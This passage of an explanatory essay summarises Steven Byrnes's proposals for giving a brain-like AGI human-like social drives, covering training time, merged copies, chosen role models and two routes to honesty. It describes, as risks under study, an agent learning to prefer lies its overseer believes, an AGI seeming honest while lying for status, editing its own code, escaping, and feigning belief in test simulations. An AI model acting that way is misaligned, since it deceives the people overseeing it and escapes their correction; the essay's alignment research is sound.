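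At that speed, 20 years of experience would take 7.3 days if the AGI could watch its videos a thousand times faster than normal. But live conversation can go only as fast as the person talks. If the AGI needs 5,000 hours of conversation, or about 40 minutes a day over a 20-year childhood, the conversations would take 208 days even if they ran around the clock.

| Assumed speedup | Time for 20 years of other experience | Share of total training time spent on 5,000 hours of talk |
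| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2 years | 22% |
| 100 times | 73 days | 74% |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 days | 97% |

Conversation takes up nearly all the training time if Byrnes's speedup is about right, but it adds only a modest amount if the speedup is a hundred times too high.

Copying the AGI would shorten its upbringing. Byrnes imagines ten copies each talking to a different person for an hour, after which the programmers merge what the copies learned. With 100 copies, 5,000 hours of talk would take about two days. He thinks ten simultaneous conversations might teach nearly as much as ten in a row, especially if they covered different subjects. However, simultaneous conversations couldn't build on one another, so an AGI could learn to make promises this way but would get little practice keeping them.

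Merging copies isn't simple either, as the toy agent shows. After its sheltered childhood, the agent had a weight of 0.5 on smiles, and ten forced smiles in a row reduced this to 0.17. Suppose instead that ten copies each see one forced smile, and each lowers its own weight by 0.05. If the programmers average the changes, the merged weight is 0.45, the same as after a single forced smile. If they add the changes, the weight falls to zero, which happens to be correct. But if they add the changes from 20 copies, the weight falls to −0.5, and the agent now dislikes smiles. A real system would need a better way to combine what its copies learn.

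Competition makes the delay more serious. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes assumes that once one group has built a brain-like AGI, others will follow within a year or two, and quite possibly within months. A team that spent 208 days on one upbringing might use up its whole lead, and it would probably need many attempts. Ten upbringings with conversation, run one after another, would take almost six years, while a rival that left out conversation could finish ten in about 73 days.

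The rival would gain this advantage whether or not its decision was sensible. Even a careful team would be tempted to cut back on live conversation, which gives the AGI its only direct experience of approval. Byrnes concludes that researchers should look for ways to minimize live interaction without losing the good motives it is supposed to produce.

### Choosing whom the AGI admires

Parents can't choose whom their children look up to, and Byrnes observes that they often have to watch their teenagers come to admire terrible people. An AGI's designers could have more influence over whom it admires. They could label the people in its videos as admirable or not, or use software that recognises particular people, and connect the labels or the software's output to the AGI's social drives.

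What they would adjust has changed as Byrnes has revised his theory. In an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he proposed two reasons why people copy those they like. If a boy likes Alice and Alice skateboards, his good feelings about her could spread to skateboarding. He might also expect her to like him more if he took it up.

Byrnes dropped the first explanation in 2025. He reasoned that the boy would gradually learn that thinking about Alice on a skateboard is pleasant but thinking about himself on one is not. In June 2026, he added a note advising people not to bother with the essay.

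Byrnes now thinks that people want approval from anyone who feels important to them. Designers would therefore presumably pick a suitable person, say Hugh, and write code that turns on the AGI's friend setting and raises its arousal whenever it recognises him. They would have to make sure the software couldn't mistake a good imitation of Hugh for him. The AGI might also undo their choice later by editing its own code. Byrnes expects it wouldn't want to if the rest of the plan had worked, but he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

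### Honesty learned from Hugh

Choosing Hugh doesn't determine what the AGI will do to please him. In July 2026, Byrnes described two ways a person can come to take pride in a trait, and he regards them as the ends of a spectrum. In his example, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think wine is wonderful, so he takes it up and enjoys their approval. On the *desire-first* route, Bob already loves drinking wine, and his pride in knowing about it grows out of that.

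The person-first route, which seems the obvious way to make an AGI honest, has a problem because Hugh reacts to what he believes. The designers choose him because he values honesty, and he shows that he is pleased when the AGI tells him the truth. But he will also be pleased by a lie he believes, and he may be annoyed when he mistakes the truth for a lie.

Suppose the toy agent gets a reward of 1 whenever Hugh thinks it has been honest, and it has two features, "I told the truth" and "Hugh thinks I told the truth". While it is young, it always tells the truth and Hugh always believes it, so both weights settle at 0.5. Later, Hugh believes ten of its lies, which raises the weight on being believed to about 0.83. He also disbelieves ten true statements, which lowers the weight on telling the truth to about 0.17. The agent now strongly prefers a lie that Hugh will believe to a truth that he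 won't.

Byrnes fears the same result in an AGI. Hugh will express approval every time he approves, including times that don't involve honesty, so Byrnes expects the AGI to develop something like an ordinary human desire for status, and to lie, cheat and steal to satisfy it. Stopping the updates in time probably wouldn't help, since he expects the AGI to learn to seem honest first.

### Honesty that grows from curiosity

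Designers taking the desire-first route would write a different drive into the reward function to make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. This drive does little for safety by itself, because any agent that pursues goals has reason to avoid confusion, even if its goals are ruthless. Byrnes hopes that the drive would have a further effect when combined with Approval Reward.

He suggests that an AGI that loved understanding might be excited to meet someone who explained things clearly and correctly, and might come to admire that person. It would then want to be the kind of AGI such a person would admire, and would take pride in being clear and honest itself.

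Byrnes calls the other possibility "cross-talk". The AGI's delight in an idea might get mixed up with its thoughts about the person hearing it, so that sharing the idea feels like giving a present. He used to explain this as a mistaken belief that other people enjoy the same things, but a clever AGI would soon correct it. He now leans towards a mechanism that doesn't depend on a false belief and so might last, although he is still quite uncertain how it works.

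An AGI with this kind of pride would tell Hugh that his favourite theory was wrong even if it expected him to be cross. Byrnes bases the idea largely on his own experience. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right. He infers that his honesty comes more from pride in being honest and correct than from fear of disapproval. A reader questioned this, suggesting that confidence in being right may include an expectation that other people will eventually agree.

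Byrnes imagines an AGI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would have read-only access to every book and website, try to work out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI, and tell them its conclusions. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is his favourite because every other plan he can think of seems worse. One difficulty is deciding how much the AGI should care about the future. If it cares too little, it will do the job badly, but if it cares too much, it may escape and act on its own.

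The desire-first route makes the result depend more on which drives the designers choose and less on which role models they choose. They can't write honesty into a reward function, but they may be able to write something like a dislike of confusion. The AGI would still need to meet people who explain things honestly during its upbringing, and it could enjoy telling people things only if it had real listeners. Byrnes also wants it to care somewhat about real people's approval, though he associates that desire with flattery as well as with respect for democratic fairness.

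### A convoluted plan

Byrnes suspects that he finds this idea comforting because it is familiar, though he also sees an advantage in copying a human temperament, since people know something about how it goes wrong. But one man's account of his own motives is weak evidence. Someone can love finding things out and still keep the answers to himself, or use them to cheat people. The plan depends most on the step from enjoying the truth to sharing it, which is also the step Byrnes understands least.

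He admits that nobody who understood algorithms but had never met a human would try to make a machine honest by combining a drive for approval with an unrelated dislike of confusion and hoping that the two would interact in the right peculiar way. The imaginary pessimist he argues with calls this a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it would survive new technology, enormous power or the AGI's ability to change its own code.

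Byrnes's imaginary optimist replies that the plan may look convoluted only because nobody has found the right way to describe it. If researchers had a good language for describing innate drives, they might be able to write the plan down in a few lines and see why it worked. They might then find better plans that evolution never tried. Byrnes wonders, for example, whether programmers could create pride in honesty by finding the relevant concepts inside the AGI and intervening directly.

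Parts of the plan may also conflict. Byrnes currently leans towards labelling the concepts of emotion that the AGI forms from video, so the AGI might have few human-like emotions of its own. He doesn't yet know whether the desire-first route would work without them.

### Why human experience cannot vouch for it

Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that an AGI with human social drives would be safe. The easy argument is that the AGI resembles people in every respect, so whatever we have observed about human character will also be true of it. The hard argument relies on a detailed understanding of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions to predict what this particular AGI will be like. Byrnes says nobody has yet written the textbook that would contain this understanding.

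Byrnes thinks the easy argument will fail because an AGI will almost certainly fall outside the human range in more than its body and upbringing. Its designers probably won't copy human drives completely, and he thinks they might more realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that has most of the effect. They might also give it ten times as many virtual neurons as a human brain could hold. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who by all accounts he knows of was a good person, with the physicist William Shockley, who in his opinion was not. Even if there were a clear link in people, he could infer little from it about a mind far beyond the human range.

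Nearly every convenient feature of the upbringing he proposes takes the AGI further outside that range. No child has grown up mostly on video at a thousand times normal speed, merged her memories with those of 99 copies of herself, or had someone else choose her heroes. Each of these might be an improvement, but each would also make evidence from humans a worse guide to how the AGI would turn out.

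Byrnes points out that some people are helping the world towards a good future with AI while others are making the problem worse, so a designer needs to know what causes the difference. The theory he wants would explain, for instance, why one adult sincerely seeks the truth and another tells people what they want to hear. It would also have to cover upbringings that no human has had, and let designers predict whether 50 hours of conversation would work as well as 5,000. Byrnes plans to start with the research on human personality, but a reader who had looked into it warned him that he might be starting from scratch, because so little is known about how personality relates to genes and the brain.

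The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that safe motives have to be human-like. He argues that an AI doesn't need perfect values if it reliably follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, and that strange motives could produce this behaviour in the situations it actually meets. He notes that an image classifier can be useful even though it makes mistakes no person would make. But he accepts that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in machines smarter than people. He also takes some comfort from the good behaviour of current AI models, though that is weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI.

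Inspecting the AGI's internal workings could provide some of the evidence that human experience can't. When the AGI told Hugh an unwelcome truth, researchers could check whether its decision depended on what was true or on how it expected Hugh to react. They would have to keep checking, because the AGI's concepts would change as it learned.

In a closed environment, designers could give the AGI chances to lie without getting caught, and compare copies that had the same drives but different amounts of live conversation. Testing how the AGI would use great power over people would be much harder. Designers can't safely give it that power, and its good behaviour in a simulation would prove little if it only pretended to believe the simulation was real. Byrnes hopes inspection and testing will both provide additional evidence, but he doubts they would be enough without the missing theory. He would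 like a plan that lists all its assumptions and a way to test each one, and he says his writing so far is very far from that.
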